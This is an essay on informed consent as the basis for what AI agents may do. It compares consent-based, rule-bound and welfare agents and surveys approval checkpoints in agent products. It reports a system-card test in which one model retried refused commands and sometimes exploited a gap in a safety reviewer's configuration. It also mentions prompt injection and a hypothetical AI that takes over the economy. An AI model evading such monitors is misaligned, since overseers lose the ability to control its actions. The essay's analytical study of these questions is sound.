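# Consent as the Basis for What AI Agents May Do

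## What is consent, and what makes it valid?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending email or running commands. These actions can spend money, reveal private information or commit someone to an arrangement, so the people who build and regulate agents need a way to decide which ones to allow. One proposal is to require informed consent, so that an agent may take a consequential action only if the person concerned has knowingly agreed to it. In practice, that person is usually the user the agent acts for, who often agrees with a click. Consent is an old idea in medicine, law and moral philosophy, and philosophers still disagree about what it is.

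Suppose Maria tells her agent to book a dentist's appointment for next week. The agent checks her calendar, searches her email for the name of her clinic, and writes to the clinic to propose Thursday at ten. The clinic replies that Thursday is fine, that it charges $60 for a late cancellation, and that it needs a list of her medicines. The agent finds the list in an old email and drafts a reply. Its settings include a checkpoint here, a point where it must stop until a person agrees. So it shows Maria an approval prompt, which reads "Confirm appointment with clinic?" above two buttons, Allow and Refuse. She clicks Allow. The agent sends the reply with the list of medicines in it, and the appointment appears in her calendar.

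### A power to change what others may do

Consent is a person's act of permitting something that would otherwise wrong them. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, gives the example of borrowing a mug. Taking it would wrong the owner before she agrees to lend it, but not after. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compared consent to promising. A promise creates an obligation for the person who makes it, while consent creates a right for someone else, and people seem to do both simply by deciding to. Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, agreed with Hurd, including that a person who could not change other people's obligations in this way would not be fully autonomous.

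In the early twentieth century, the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld supplied terms that can describe consent. Maria has a claim that others keep out of her email, and they have a matching duty to keep out. She also has a power, meaning the ability to change such claims and duties by a voluntary act. When she uses it to consent, the other party's duty ends and that party is at liberty to read her email.

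Keiser (2022) explains in *The Case for Consent Pluralism* that consent releases others only from duties owed to the person who gives it. Maria's consent therefore removes her own complaint, but not other people's complaints or independent objections to the act. Sometimes a person may also act without consent, for example by taking someone's car to drive a sick child to hospital. Consent also matters to bystanders. Bolinger notes that people who see a mug taken without permission have some reason to help the owner get it back, but not if she lent it. Maria's email provider is in much the same position when an unfamiliar program starts reading her messages.

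### A state of mind or a communication

On the mental view, Maria only has to be in a certain state of mind to use this power. Hurd takes that state to be an intention that the other person do the thing. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, takes it to be waiving one's objection, so words and gestures are evidence of consent but not part of it. Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, supports the mental view with an example. A man writes to a friend asking to stay at his house. The friend reads the letter on Monday and posts a yes that evening, and the man reads it on Wednesday. It seems obvious that the friend consented on Monday and the man found out on Wednesday.

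On the communicative view, consent requires outward behaviour. *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty 2019) argues that consent always requires some public behaviour, and requires actual communication when the stakes are high. *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (Alexander, Hurd and Westen 2016), a reply to an earlier statement of Dougherty's view, accepts that promises require communication but denies that consent does. Bolinger argues that the purpose of consent is to let people deal with each other more closely than their rights would otherwise allow, and that it can do this only if the recipient can tell whether he has it. She concludes that communicative behaviour is ordinarily enough, and that a private intention to consent is not strictly necessary.

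These writers mostly had sex, surgery and property in mind, but the dispute has a practical edge for software, because an agent has only the behaviour to go on. Alexander separates two faults here. Wrongdoing is acting when the person has not really consented. Culpability is acting without believing that she has. Applied to Maria, the distinction gives four cases:

| Maria's state of mind | What the agent has | Verdict on the mental view |
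| --- | --- | --- |
| Willing | A click on Allow | No wrong and no blame |
| Willing | No click | No wrong, but blame for going ahead |
| Unwilling (she hit the wrong button) | A click on Allow | A wrong, but no blame |
| Unwilling | No click | A wrong, and blame for it |

Critics of the mental view object that it counts a person as consenting if they are willing but never say so. Keiser argues that going ahead without evidence is itself a wrong, much as firing at random into a crowd is wrong even if every bullet misses. On this account, others have a duty not to act against Maria's will and a second duty not to take an unjustified risk of doing so. A click can be enough to meet the second duty but not the first. This seems the most useful account for agents because it explains why the click matters without treating it as the whole of consent.

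Designers have more reason to worry about the mistaken click, because the agent wrongs Maria and the log shows no problem. It is unclear whether software has beliefs, but the people who decided to count a click as a yes had beliefs about how often users who click really agree. If they knew that many users press Allow just to clear the screen, the click gave them little reason to think that Maria had agreed, and they are to blame. Bolinger describes a "fair transaction" model, due to Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, that accounts for this. It lets a person rely on what he reasonably takes to be consent, provided that he has treated the other party fairly.

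Hurtig goes further and denies that consent transforms anything. If valid consent removes a decisive reason against an act, it can make a difference only where there was such a reason. Hurtig's example is a man who agrees to a large facial tattoo that will be expensive, painful, ugly and permanent, and that he will enjoy only briefly. If he does not know that there is decisive reason against the tattoo, he lacks relevant knowledge. If he knows and agrees anyway, he is irrational, and so not fully competent. Either way his consent is invalid, and the same is true of every case where consent could have made a difference.

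The argument is ingenious, but it sets too high a standard for competence. If Maria accepts Thursday knowing that Friday would suit her better, nobody would call her incompetent to book a dental appointment. Hurtig replies that depression and drunkenness count against competence because they make people irrational, so irrationality should count by itself. But those conditions damage the ability to choose, and a person can have that ability and use it badly. Hurtig also doubts that a refusal can be a reason in its own right, because it either rests on some further reason, which is then the one that matters, or creates a reason out of nothing. Hurd would presumably say that creating such a reason is the magic of consent, which Hurtig does not believe in. Hurtig would still keep the institutions that require consent, because they protect people from one another's limited altruism and poor knowledge,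 so a designer could accept the whole argument and still build the checkpoint.

### Authorisation and procedure

The term "informed consent" comes from medicine and research, where it has two meanings. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, call the first an autonomous authorisation. A person gives it when she intentionally authorises someone to proceed, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not authorised it, and patients often submit to doctors in the same way. To authorise is to use one's own authority to give another the right to act, and to take on some responsibility for the result. Maria therefore shares responsibility for the email to the clinic if her click was an authorisation, but it is hard to see why she would if she was only getting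 rid of a prompt.

In the other sense, consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, which may require a signature, a witness or a one-day wait. A person can consent in one sense without consenting in the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, aged nineteen, who gives a kidney to her injured twin after detailed discussion with the transplant team, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. A patient can also satisfy the rules without authorising anything, as when health professionals talk of "consenting the patient", which sometimes means only getting a signature on a form.

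An approval prompt is an institutional procedure of this kind. The developer decides that a click on Allow counts, and an auditor can check the log of clicks but not what Maria understood. Large organisations need some such procedure, but it becomes a problem when a company offers the log as proof of authorisation. A person can understand enough to authorise something without receiving the disclosure that a procedure requires. The legal doctrine of informed consent is mainly about what doctors must tell patients, but a physician about to undergo a familiar treatment may not need to be told anything. Similarly, if Maria used to run the clinic's front desk, she already knows about the fee and the medicines, so the bare prompt may be enough for her, though it would not be for most people.

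### The conditions of validity

Consent is valid when it changes what others may do because the person giving it was competent, informed, free and not deceived. The philosopher John Kleinig holds that invalid consent isn't consent, just as an invalid vote isn't a vote. Hurtig answers that an invalid argument is still an argument, and ordinary usage seems to support Hurtig. The most convenient list of criteria for this report comes from the computer scientist Singh, who wants consent to govern software agents. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists nine criteria and sorts them by three standards that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas applied to communication: whether what is said is objectively true, whether the speaker has the right beliefs and intentions, and whether the social context justifies saying it.

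The objective standard includes visibility and free will. Visibility means that others can observe the consent. Maria's click meets this condition, but it is doubtful that a minute's silence would, even if the prompt treated it as a yes, because she may just have left the room. Free will means that nobody coerces her. Her consent would not be free if her employer told her to approve whatever the agent proposed or lose her job.

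Four criteria concern the consenting person's mind. The truth criterion, as Singh words it, requires that the person's beliefs be "true and complete". Nobody has complete beliefs about anything, so the milder standard of substantial understanding seems better. According to Hurtig, a person should know things such as what the act is for, how it serves that purpose, and its likely benefits and risks. People also consent to an act under a particular description. Someone who agrees to lend a hammer has not agreed to lend an offensive weapon. Similarly, Maria thought she was confirming a time, so she may not have agreed to send a medical record.

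Capacity means mental fitness. Hurtig counts excruciating pain among the things that can remove it, which complicates dental bookings, since some people book because they are in pain. A dull ache surely leaves Maria fit to choose a time, though it is unclear from the criterion where the line falls. Cognition means that she believes and intends what the consent requires, so she lacks it if she mistakes Allow for the button that closes the window. Attention means that she uses her faculties. If Maria means to approve the booking but clicks during a phone call without reading a word, she lacks attention.

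The practical criteria are statutes, power and honesty. Statutes are the formal rules about who can consent, with age as the standard example, and they are what Carol ran into. Power requires that the party receiving consent not subjugate the person giving it. Singh observes that people accept whatever terms software companies offer, partly because the terms are complex and partly because nobody will negotiate them. Maria's agreement would count for less if the only clinic in town took bookings solely through this agent, on the company's terms, even though nobody would be threatening her. Honesty requires that the party asking not mislead her. A prompt that mentions the appointment but omits the medicines is at best careless. If someone worded it that way to get more clicks on Allow, it is deceptive, and deception can invalidate consent even when the other criteria are met.

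Singh gives no thresholds and no ranking, so the table can't be used to decide a case in which Maria was fairly attentive and slightly misinformed, but it is still good for finding faults. The click establishes only one of the nine, visibility. The company can check Maria's age and the wording of its own prompt. For most of the rest, it has to infer her probable state of mind from how it designed the request.

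### Scope and withdrawal

Valid consent permits only a limited set of actions, called its scope. A person can consent broadly, letting someone else act within general guidelines, or narrowly, to one carefully described procedure. Maria's click plausibly covers the reply to the clinic. Whether it also covers paying the $60 if she falls ill on Thursday, or moving a meeting that clashes, depends on how one interprets a permission, and there are competing theories about how to do so.

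European data protection law sets a fairly strict standard for consent to the use of personal data. As Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) explain in *Can AI be Consentful?*, the General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and a person must give it separately for each purpose and can withdraw it at any time. By that standard, permission to find the clinic's address in Maria's email would not cover using the same messages for advertising.

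Withdrawing consent is harder than it sounds. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that someone can consent at a single moment to the use of her data in training a model, but cannot take it back in the same way, because the data's influence stays in the model. Similarly, Maria can stop an email reply only before it is sent. Afterwards she can forbid further messages and ask the clinic to delete the list, but the clinic has already read it. A right to withdraw therefore protects her best before the agent acts, and an agent that acts within a second of her click leaves her almost no time to use it. She also has to signal that she has changed her mind. On the mental view, her permission may end as soon as she privately changes her mind, while the agent continues to act on its record of her consent.

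### What consent is not

Wanting something is different from permitting it. Bolinger imagines a world in which desire replaces consent, so that surgery on Arnold is permissible only if he stably and autonomously wants it. Arnold asks Beth to operate. If he discovers halfway through that he did not really want the operation, Beth has seriously wronged him, and no request of his could have protected her from that risk. Consent lets Arnold settle the matter by giving permission. An agent that correctly predicts that Maria would like Thursday at ten has learned her preference and, at most, her hypothetical consent, meaning what she would agree to if asked.

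An instruction is closer to consent, since a request usually implies consent to the thing requested. If Maria tells an agent to book her a dentist's appointment, she consents to the booking, but not obviously to every means of getting one. She also can't consent on someone else's behalf. If she tells the agent to check her husband's private calendar, it still needs his permission. Consent can also exist without an instruction. Maria might say that the agent may move her yoga class if it needs to, and be just as happy if it doesn't.

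A login is evidence of identity, since whoever opened the session had Maria's password or her phone, but it doesn't show what she has agreed to since. Technical access is the easiest of the four to mistake for consent, because software engineers call it "permission" too. When Maria connected her email account, the agent became able to open every message in it, including her divorce lawyer's. That doesn't mean she agreed to let it read them all, just as giving a neighbour a key to feed the cat doesn't mean agreeing to let them open the desk drawers.

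## Why rest an agent's permission to act on consent?

An agent that can open Maria's accounts still needs some basis for deciding what it may do with them. Suppose she has $40,000 in a savings fund and, after the market falls, orders the agent to sell all of it. The agent advises against selling. It has seen that the fund charges an $800 exit fee until March, and she once told it that the money was for her retirement. She repeats the order.

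The agent's response depends on its design. A rule-bound agent has a fixed list of forbidden acts and carries out any other order. A welfare agent does what it judges best for Maria. A consent agent explains what the sale involves, checks that she still wants it, and then does as she says. The table gives three possible reasons for her order and what each agent would do, assuming that the rule-bound agent's list forbids sales above $10,000.

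| Why Maria wants to sell | Rule-bound agent | Welfare agent | Consent agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She is frightened, and will regret it by spring | Refuses | Refuses | Warns her, then sells |
| She wants to lend the money to her sister, who faces eviction | Refuses | Refuses, unless it knows about the sister and gives her enough weight | Warns her, then sells |
| She thinks the exit fee is $8 | Refuses without correcting her | Refuses, whether or not it corrects her | Corrects her and asks again |

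The consent agent does worst in the first case, so anyone who prefers it has to accept that some people will lose money that either of the other agents would have saved.

### Fixed rules and good judgement

Maria can read a fixed list before she buys the agent, an auditor can test it, and nobody can talk the agent out of it. But whoever wrote the $10,000 limit knew nothing about her sister. Without the limit, the same agent sells at once and never mentions the fee, because it follows any order the list doesn't forbid. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) illustrates the trouble with literal obedience through King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Singh holds that in complex settings nobody can write constraints that are both inflexible and effective. That seems too strong for some acts, since a ban on emailing passwords would work well enough, but it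 is about right for selling investments, which is sometimes foolish and sometimes urgent.

The welfare agent needs an account of what is best for Maria, and Gabriel considers several. It could infer her preferences from her behaviour, but many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour, which gives the least evidence about rare situations such as emergencies. It could ask what she would want if she were rational and informed, but then somebody has to decide how to correct her actual wishes. Or it could serve her objective interests, such as health, security, relationships and autonomy. Gabriel thinks this has much to recommend it, partly because people broadly agree on the core elements of well-being. But autonomy is one of those interests, so stopping the sale to protect another of them would damage Maria's autonomy.

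Stopping her would be paternalism, overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Plato approved of this in medicine, because he thought the sick should submit to those who know how to treat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* asks why anyone should disagree, given that the modern requirement of consent lets one patient veto the advice of many experts. The usual answer, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, is that people know their own good best and care about it most. Doctors know little about a patient's non-medical interests, just as the agent may know nothing about the sister.

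That answer depends on the person knowing more than the agent, which becomes less likely as software improves. The encyclopedia raises the possibility that patients will refuse treatments that a highly reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had. If Maria's agent knew about the sister and could predict Maria's regrets very accurately, the argument from knowledge would favour overriding her. A defender of consent therefore needs a reason that holds even when the agent is right.

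A well-known case in medicine is similar. Doctors may know that a transfusion would save a Jehovah's Witness, but most people think they must not force it on a competent adult who refuses. The encyclopedia points out that some Witnesses believe they must refuse a transfusion but don't believe that a forced one would ruin their lives. Forcing one on them might not harm them at all, but it would still wrong them. Money is less intimate than blood, though. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin remarked that he could move out of a house he disliked but not out of his body, so the argument is weaker for Maria than for the patient.

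Another reason to require consent is that nobody should live under someone else's arbitrary control, even if that person uses it kindly. According to the encyclopedia, bioethicists rarely argue this way, but the argument fits the welfare agent well. If Maria can sell only when the agent agrees with her, she depends on its approval even in a year when it approves everything. This argument can't fully explain why consent is needed, because doctors still need it when they are monitored too closely to abuse their power.

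### Demski's golems

The AI researcher Abram Demski has sketched an idea of helping someone without aiming at the best result for them. He starts with a golem that suffers terribly at every moment but says it wants to go on living. Someone who cares only about pleasure and suffering would kill it, while someone who cares about satisfying preferences would leave it alone. A friend of Demski's would also leave it alone, but because its life is none of our business.

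To separate the last two positions, Demski describes a second golem that hates its existence and would prefer to die, but can't admit this to itself and believes that it loves life. Satisfying its real preference seems to mean killing it, while respecting its autonomy means leaving it alive. One could talk to it about what it wants, but working to convince it that it wants to die would take away some of its autonomy.

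Demski then imagines a household robot that acts only with its owner's informed consent. It stands idle until it is confident that the owner has read the instruction booklet. Even watching the owner requires consent, so the packaging carries prominent warnings. The owner can allow it to ask questions about her commands, but it won't steer the conversation towards her private life, even if doing so would teach it the most about how to help. It does put cream in her coffee without asking, because she expects it to. If it needed explicit consent for everything, she would have to approve each movement of its arm.

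One reader objected that people value autonomy, so an AI that learned human values properly would learn to respect it. The reader added that if people turned out not to value autonomy, there would be no reason to impose it on them. Demski replied that consent is useful in case the learning goes wrong. An agent that has misunderstood Maria's values will confidently pursue the wrong thing, but she has a chance to notice if she has to understand and approve the plan. The requirement also rules out satisfying people by manipulating what they want, since that usually involves fooling them. This seems the best practical argument for the consent agent, because it assumes only that the agent may be wrong without knowing it, not that Maria knows best.

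Demski concedes that the robot has to work out what its owner believes, to know whether she is informed, and what she wants, to know whether she consents. Working out these two things is most of what makes a welfare agent hard to build. Demski also concedes that the principle gives odd results for anyone who can't consent. People rightly take animals to the vet even when the animals protest, and a robot that needed a baby's permission could never change the baby's nappy. Few researchers have taken the idea further. JenniferRM's *Consent*, an index page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, listed only three posts in March 2026, including Demski's.

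### An answer for the person affected

Human professionals already have a procedure much like the consent agent's. A fiduciary, such as a physician or a trustee, must put another person's interests first. *The fiduciary obligation of the physician-researcher in phase IV trials* describes the legal scholar Frankel's view that most fiduciary duties are defaults, which the other person can waive. For her to waive one, the fiduciary must warn her that she is on her own in this transaction, and she must have the legal capacity to bargain independently and the information to decide. Maria's agent could follow the same steps, protecting her savings by default. If she wants to sell, it tells her that the sale would go against its advice and explains the fee, and if she insists, the decision is hers.

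Singh makes a related argument about accountability. Much work on responsible AI takes place before release, through checklists for developers and tests of an algorithm's statistical fairness. Singh is concerned with what an agent does at run time, among people its developers never met. His example is an agent about to post a photograph of its user, Alice, with some friends. No developer could have known who would be in the picture or how they would feel about it. The agent can find out by asking them or the agents that act for them.

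Singh expects people to contest decisions like this more often, especially when software makes them without a human in between, and thinks consent would be a crucial part of any justification. Other designs can also justify their decisions, since a rule-bound agent can point to its list and a welfare agent can keep a record of its reasoning. Those records may satisfy an auditor, but a friend who objects to the photograph has no particular reason to accept them. She does have reason to accept "You agreed to this" as an answer, provided that her consent was valid.

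Accountability at run time doesn't replace accountability for design, though. Somebody decided that posting a photograph would trigger a request and that tagging its location would not. If the friend's complaint is about the location, whoever made that choice should answer for it. Singh was also proposing a research programme rather than reporting on a system anyone had built, and said in 2022 that AI researchers had not yet studied consent.

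### Respect for boundaries

Andrew Critch and several other AI safety researchers start from a different idea, that an AI should respect boundaries. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects their work. Critch uses "boundary" to mean an approximate causal separation between regions, and his examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. An AI can follow this approach without a theory of the good life, as long as it recognises where a person's body, home or data begins and stays out unless that person lets it in.

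In Critch's example, a homeowner lets an electrician into her house to repair the wiring. Her consent opens the boundary only for that purpose. He may not use her thermostat to send messages from her email account, even though the thermostat is electrical.

The researcher known as Davidad wants to state such boundaries precisely enough for a computer to check an AI's plans against them. The mathematical tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables B that screens off the inside of a system, I, from its environment, E. Once B is known, the inside gives no further information about the environment, so P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) × P(E | B). Davidad considers defending people's boundaries much less ambitious than serving "human values". Defending boundaries would cover violence and pandemics, which cross the boundary from outside, but not cancer, which grows inside it.

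Critch also argues from bargaining theory. Each party to a negotiation has a fallback, which is what it would have if the talks failed, and the fallback is secure only if something protects it from the other side. For many people, that protected fallback is their home. A person who refuses an agent needs similar protection. Maria's power to say no is worth little if the agent can punish her for using it, for example by delaying her other transfers until she agrees.

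Joe Carlsmith defends a similar ideal in an essay on how to treat beings whose values differ from one's own. He imagines a community of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on paperclips. A liberal may find this pointless but leaves them alone, because they are using their own money and garages. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for preferences about what other people do in a space that is properly their own. A welfare agent has such preferences by design, and the same sort of reason that leads it to stop Maria's sale also applies to improving her taste in television.

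A commenter on the compilation doubts that respect for boundaries would be enough. Suppose an AI takes over running the economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops. Everyone dies, although the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. The reply was that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, but this doesn't cover an AI that never made the promise.

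### When consent is too little or too much

Some acts are wrong even when the person affected consents to them. Nobody can sell himself into slavery, and the encyclopedia suggests that the right to leave a clinical trial may be inalienable too. Suppose Maria doesn't trust herself with money and wants to give the agent irrevocable control of her savings. If her case is like the trial, she can authorise the sale but not the irrevocable control. A slavery contract would be wrong even if a clear-headed parent agreed to it for the sake of her children. This counts against the possible defence that consent to slavery is never valid because nobody who was informed and free would give it.

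Other acts need little or no consent. Doctors treat unconscious patients in emergencies. The encyclopedia also describes a busy nurse who sees that a patient knows very little about blood draws. She doesn't owe him a long explanation of the remote risks of a clean needle, but she mustn't hold him down if he refuses. By the same reasoning, an agent can put Maria's bank statements in date order without an informed decision from her, but should stop if she objects.

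Defenders of consent sometimes reply that these cases involve hidden consent. They say the patient who holds out his arm consents tacitly, and the unconscious patient gives "presumed consent". The encyclopedia distinguishes two meanings of this last phrase. If it means that the patient presumably did consent, it is usually false. If it means that he would have consented had he been able to, it may well be true, but that is hypothetical consent, so the doctor is relying on a prediction about the patient and not on anything he did.

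Consent also can't do much about some risks. In studies of anonymised health records, the main danger is a data breach. Few patients can assess that risk, so the encyclopedia suggests that legal and technical safeguards may protect them better than consent does. Maria is no better able to judge how secure her agent's servers are, so asking her about it would mostly shift the blame to her.

Another problem with tacit consent is that it can expand to cover everyone. John Locke held that a person becomes subject to a government's laws only by consenting, but he also counted living in the country as tacit consent. In Singh's summary, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected that this makes the requirement empty, because the government then has the same authority over people who never agreed as over people who did. Pitkin thought that people should judge a government's legitimacy by its moral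 character, and she stressed a duty to resist tyranny.

A software company can repeat Locke's move with one sentence in its terms, saying that continued use of the agent counts as consent to whatever it does. Under those terms, Maria has consented even to the welfare agent blocking her sale. A reasonable test for tacit consent is whether the person could have refused by some ordinary act that the other side would have recognised. The patient at the blood draw can pull back his arm, and the nurse will stop. Maria has no such option, because she can refuse only by giving up the agent altogether.

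### Who holds the right to give permission

A deeper objection is that consent can't be the starting point, because it depends on rights people already have. If consent is a waiver, as Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, someone must already hold the right being waived. Before an agent can ask for permission, it has to identify whose right the action would otherwise violate.

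Maria's sale affects several people. The fund manager loses a fee, her sister gets a loan, and her daughter may inherit less. The consent agent asks only Maria, because the money is hers. Property law, not her consent to the sale, makes it hers. If she owned the fund jointly with her husband, the agent could ask her the same question and get the same well-informed answer, but it would also need his consent, which it couldn't work out from the idea of consent itself.

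A person's autonomy can't show which decisions are his to make. In the encyclopedia's example, a patient demands the next available kidney, freely and with full understanding of what he is asking, but he has no right to it because other people are ahead of him on the waiting list. Whatever does show which decisions are his also seems to explain why his consent matters. An appeal to self-ownership has a similar problem. Owning oneself could just mean having the final say about oneself, which restates the requirement, or it could mean having a particular list of rights, in which case somebody has to defend the list.

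To settle the rights by agreement, people would first need to know whose agreement counted and what each of them had to bargain with. A man who has fenced off the only well in a village will want to bargain as its owner, while his neighbours will say that he is trespassing. Requiring everyone's agreement doesn't avoid the difficulty, because it gives each person a veto, and a veto is itself a right. The conditions for valid consent have the same problem, since somebody has to decide whether silence counts as a yes before anyone can consent by staying silent.

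Critch's boundaries are at best a partial way out. He thinks people can observe them in the world by measuring how information flows, without anyone having to assign them. This is plausible for skin, but it doesn't settle who owns property. A thief's locked garage is as well separated from the street as an honest neighbour's, and the stolen bicycles inside still aren't his. Maria's savings have no physical boundary, because they are an entry in a ledger, like most of what software agents handle. Carlsmith admits that it is hard to say when something becomes "someone's", and asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory.

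The objection succeeds against the claim that consent is the foundation of what agents may do, but it is much weaker against the more modest claim that consent should decide most questions within a small set of rules. Gabriel describes moral principles with this nested structure. Under Mill's harm principle, people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else, and Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must obey human orders unless obeying would injure a human being. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an engineering version, in which hard-coded gates control certain actions while the rest of the agent's reasoning stays flexible.

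Maria's case might need only a few rules. The law determines who owns the fund, and she can't give the agent irrevocable control of it. The agent may act without asking in an emergency or on trivial matters, but it needs her explicit consent for a sale of this size. Within those limits the decision is hers, even if she chooses to pay $800 and get nothing in return.

This agent also follows rules, but they differ from the rule-bound agent's. Unlike a ban on sales above $10,000, which fixes the outcome for every user in advance, a rule that the owner decides about sales fixes only who chooses. The ban on irrevocable control is closer to the ban on large sales, though, and a designer who kept adding protections like it would end up with a long list and a paternalistic agent.

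Somebody also has to write the rules. Gabriel argues that since people disagree about morality, the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles for AI rather than to identify the true moral theory and build it in. Property and contract law already supply some of the rules. A company that builds agents has a good deal of discretion over the rest, and if it earns commission on trades, it has a reason to classify a sale as trivial.

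## When should an agent stop and ask?

A company that decides which actions count as trivial also decides where its agent will stop to ask. Each stop takes the user's time and attention, but each action taken without one leaves a decision to the agent. Suppose Maria tells her agent to get her to her sister's for the last weekend in May. The agent compares flights, picks a nonrefundable one for $400, fills in the passenger form, pays, puts the trip in her calendar and emails her sister the arrival time. It could stop to ask Maria before each of these six steps or before none of them.

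### How a checkpoint works

A language model can't buy a ticket by itself. It produces a request, typically the name of a tool plus details such as the airline, date, price and card to charge. The software around the model then decides what to do with the request.

The first step is to decide which actions need the user's approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 papers and 21 agent products and found several ways of doing this. Some products ask about every action. Others check each action against a list of dangerous commands, or against rules the user has written. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asks only when a command would reach outside it. A few systems estimate the risk of each action and ask when it exceeds a threshold. Microsoft's agent framework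 also lets an agent ask when its confidence is low.

If a request needs the user's approval, the software holds it and shows a prompt. The simplest prompt offers only Allow and Refuse. Many add "always allow", which creates a standing permission. Some also let the user edit the request, so Maria could correct the date and approve the rest. The software then runs the request if she approves it, or drops it and tells the model that she refused.

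UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of teaching slides for people who build agents, also recommends that the software recheck that the conditions still hold just before it acts, and that it keep a receipt for everything it does. According to the slides, an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state, never a goal. If the fare rises to $520 while Maria is reading the prompt, her approval doesn't cover the purchase at the new fare.

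An agent may try again after being refused. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this using Auto-review, a second model that checks some of an agent's commands and can block them. Each run began just after Auto-review had refused a command. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the refusal in the test. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, tried in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited a gap in Auto-review's configuration.

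It also matters whether the model or separate software determines which actions need approval. In some designs, separate software intercepts every request, and the model can't skip it. In others, the developer instructs the model to pause before certain actions, so the model determines whether its own action needs approval. Wang and colleagues call written rules that only the model enforces "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". They worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads. Instructions that mislead the model about its task may also cause it to ignore its rules.

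Separate software has the opposite weakness, because it can sort only by what it recognises. It can easily detect a payment, but it can barely distinguish an email that gives Maria's sister an arrival time from one that reveals a diagnosis. Most agents probably need both methods.

### One action, one plan or one kind of risk

Fifteen of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026 asked for approval while the agent was running. They differed in how much one approval covered.

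| What the user approves | Products in the survey | Prompts on Maria's trip | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each action | Claude Code, Cursor and Manus by default | Six | Many prompts, most with little context |
| The whole plan | Devin | One, before the search | Nobody knows the details yet |
| Actions above some level of risk | Codex comes closest | One or two, for the payment and perhaps the email | Someone has to sort actions in advance |

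Asking about each action gives Maria the most chances to intervene, but it scales badly. Wang and colleagues say that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that users become "OK-button machines". The common prompts also tend to show the least information, often one line of raw command. The most informative displays, such as a before-and-after view of a changed file, usually accompany rarer kinds of request.

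A plan lets Maria judge the trip as a whole, which is hard when the steps arrive one at a time. But she approves it before the agent has found anything out. She may agree to "the cheapest flight on Friday" without knowing that it lands at one in the morning. By UT Austin's standard, she has approved a goal. Devin, a coding agent, deals with this by asking about the plan and again about the finished code. Maria's agent could similarly show her the plan, then stop again before it pays.

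Sorting by risk looks the most promising. Wang and colleagues report that a research system called RTBAS, which asks only about risky actions, prevented every targeted attack in its tests and lost only 2% in usefulness. No product in their survey had adopted it, though Codex's sandbox works on a similar principle. They also cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But a sandbox has to be set up correctly, and a kind of action that is usually safe can sometimes do harm. Adding a trip to Maria's calendar could hurt her if she has told her employer that she is ill and the employer can see the calendar.

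*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 she is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At level 3 she is a consultant, so the agent leads but asks for her preferences along the way. At level 4 she is an approver, and the agent turns to her only when it can't proceed alone, because it has failed, needs a password or needs her approval for a consequential action. At level 5 she is an observer, who can only watch the agent and switch it off.

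Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a choice for the developer. A very capable agent can still ask before every step, and a weak one can run unattended if its task is simple enough. The choice affects what the user's consent means. An agent that treats Maria as a consultant would ask her what she wants from a flight, such as a low price or a reasonable arrival time. An agent that treats her as an approver would pick a flight and ask her to confirm it. She can refuse in both cases, but in the second she may never learn that there was a better flight an hour later.

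They recommend level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, but leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. They also doubt that an approval step adds much safety. In their view, an agent that can do something dangerous after one simple approval poses risks similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

### What developers promise

Meta has one of the clearest published schemes for when an agent should ask. Its personal agent, Muse, needs the user's approval for every purchase. For other tasks, the user can let Muse act without asking each time and choose how long the permission lasts. A separate security agent, Sentinel, checks what Muse does against the permissions the user has granted. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta's claim that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it.

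Other companies have different rules for when an agent must stop. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, its agent stops before creating, modifying, sending, posting or deleting anything in an external system. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* explains that Claude Code can read files in the folder where the user starts it, but must ask before changing code or systems unless the user has given persistent permission. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* describes a mode in which its coding agent asks about every action, a setting under which it works more freely but still asks before deploying or deleting something, and a "Bypass" mode in which every action runs.

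These policies use the type of action to determine when an agent should stop and ask, which is easy to explain and fairly easy to enforce. They don't depend on how much money is at stake or how likely the agent is to be wrong.

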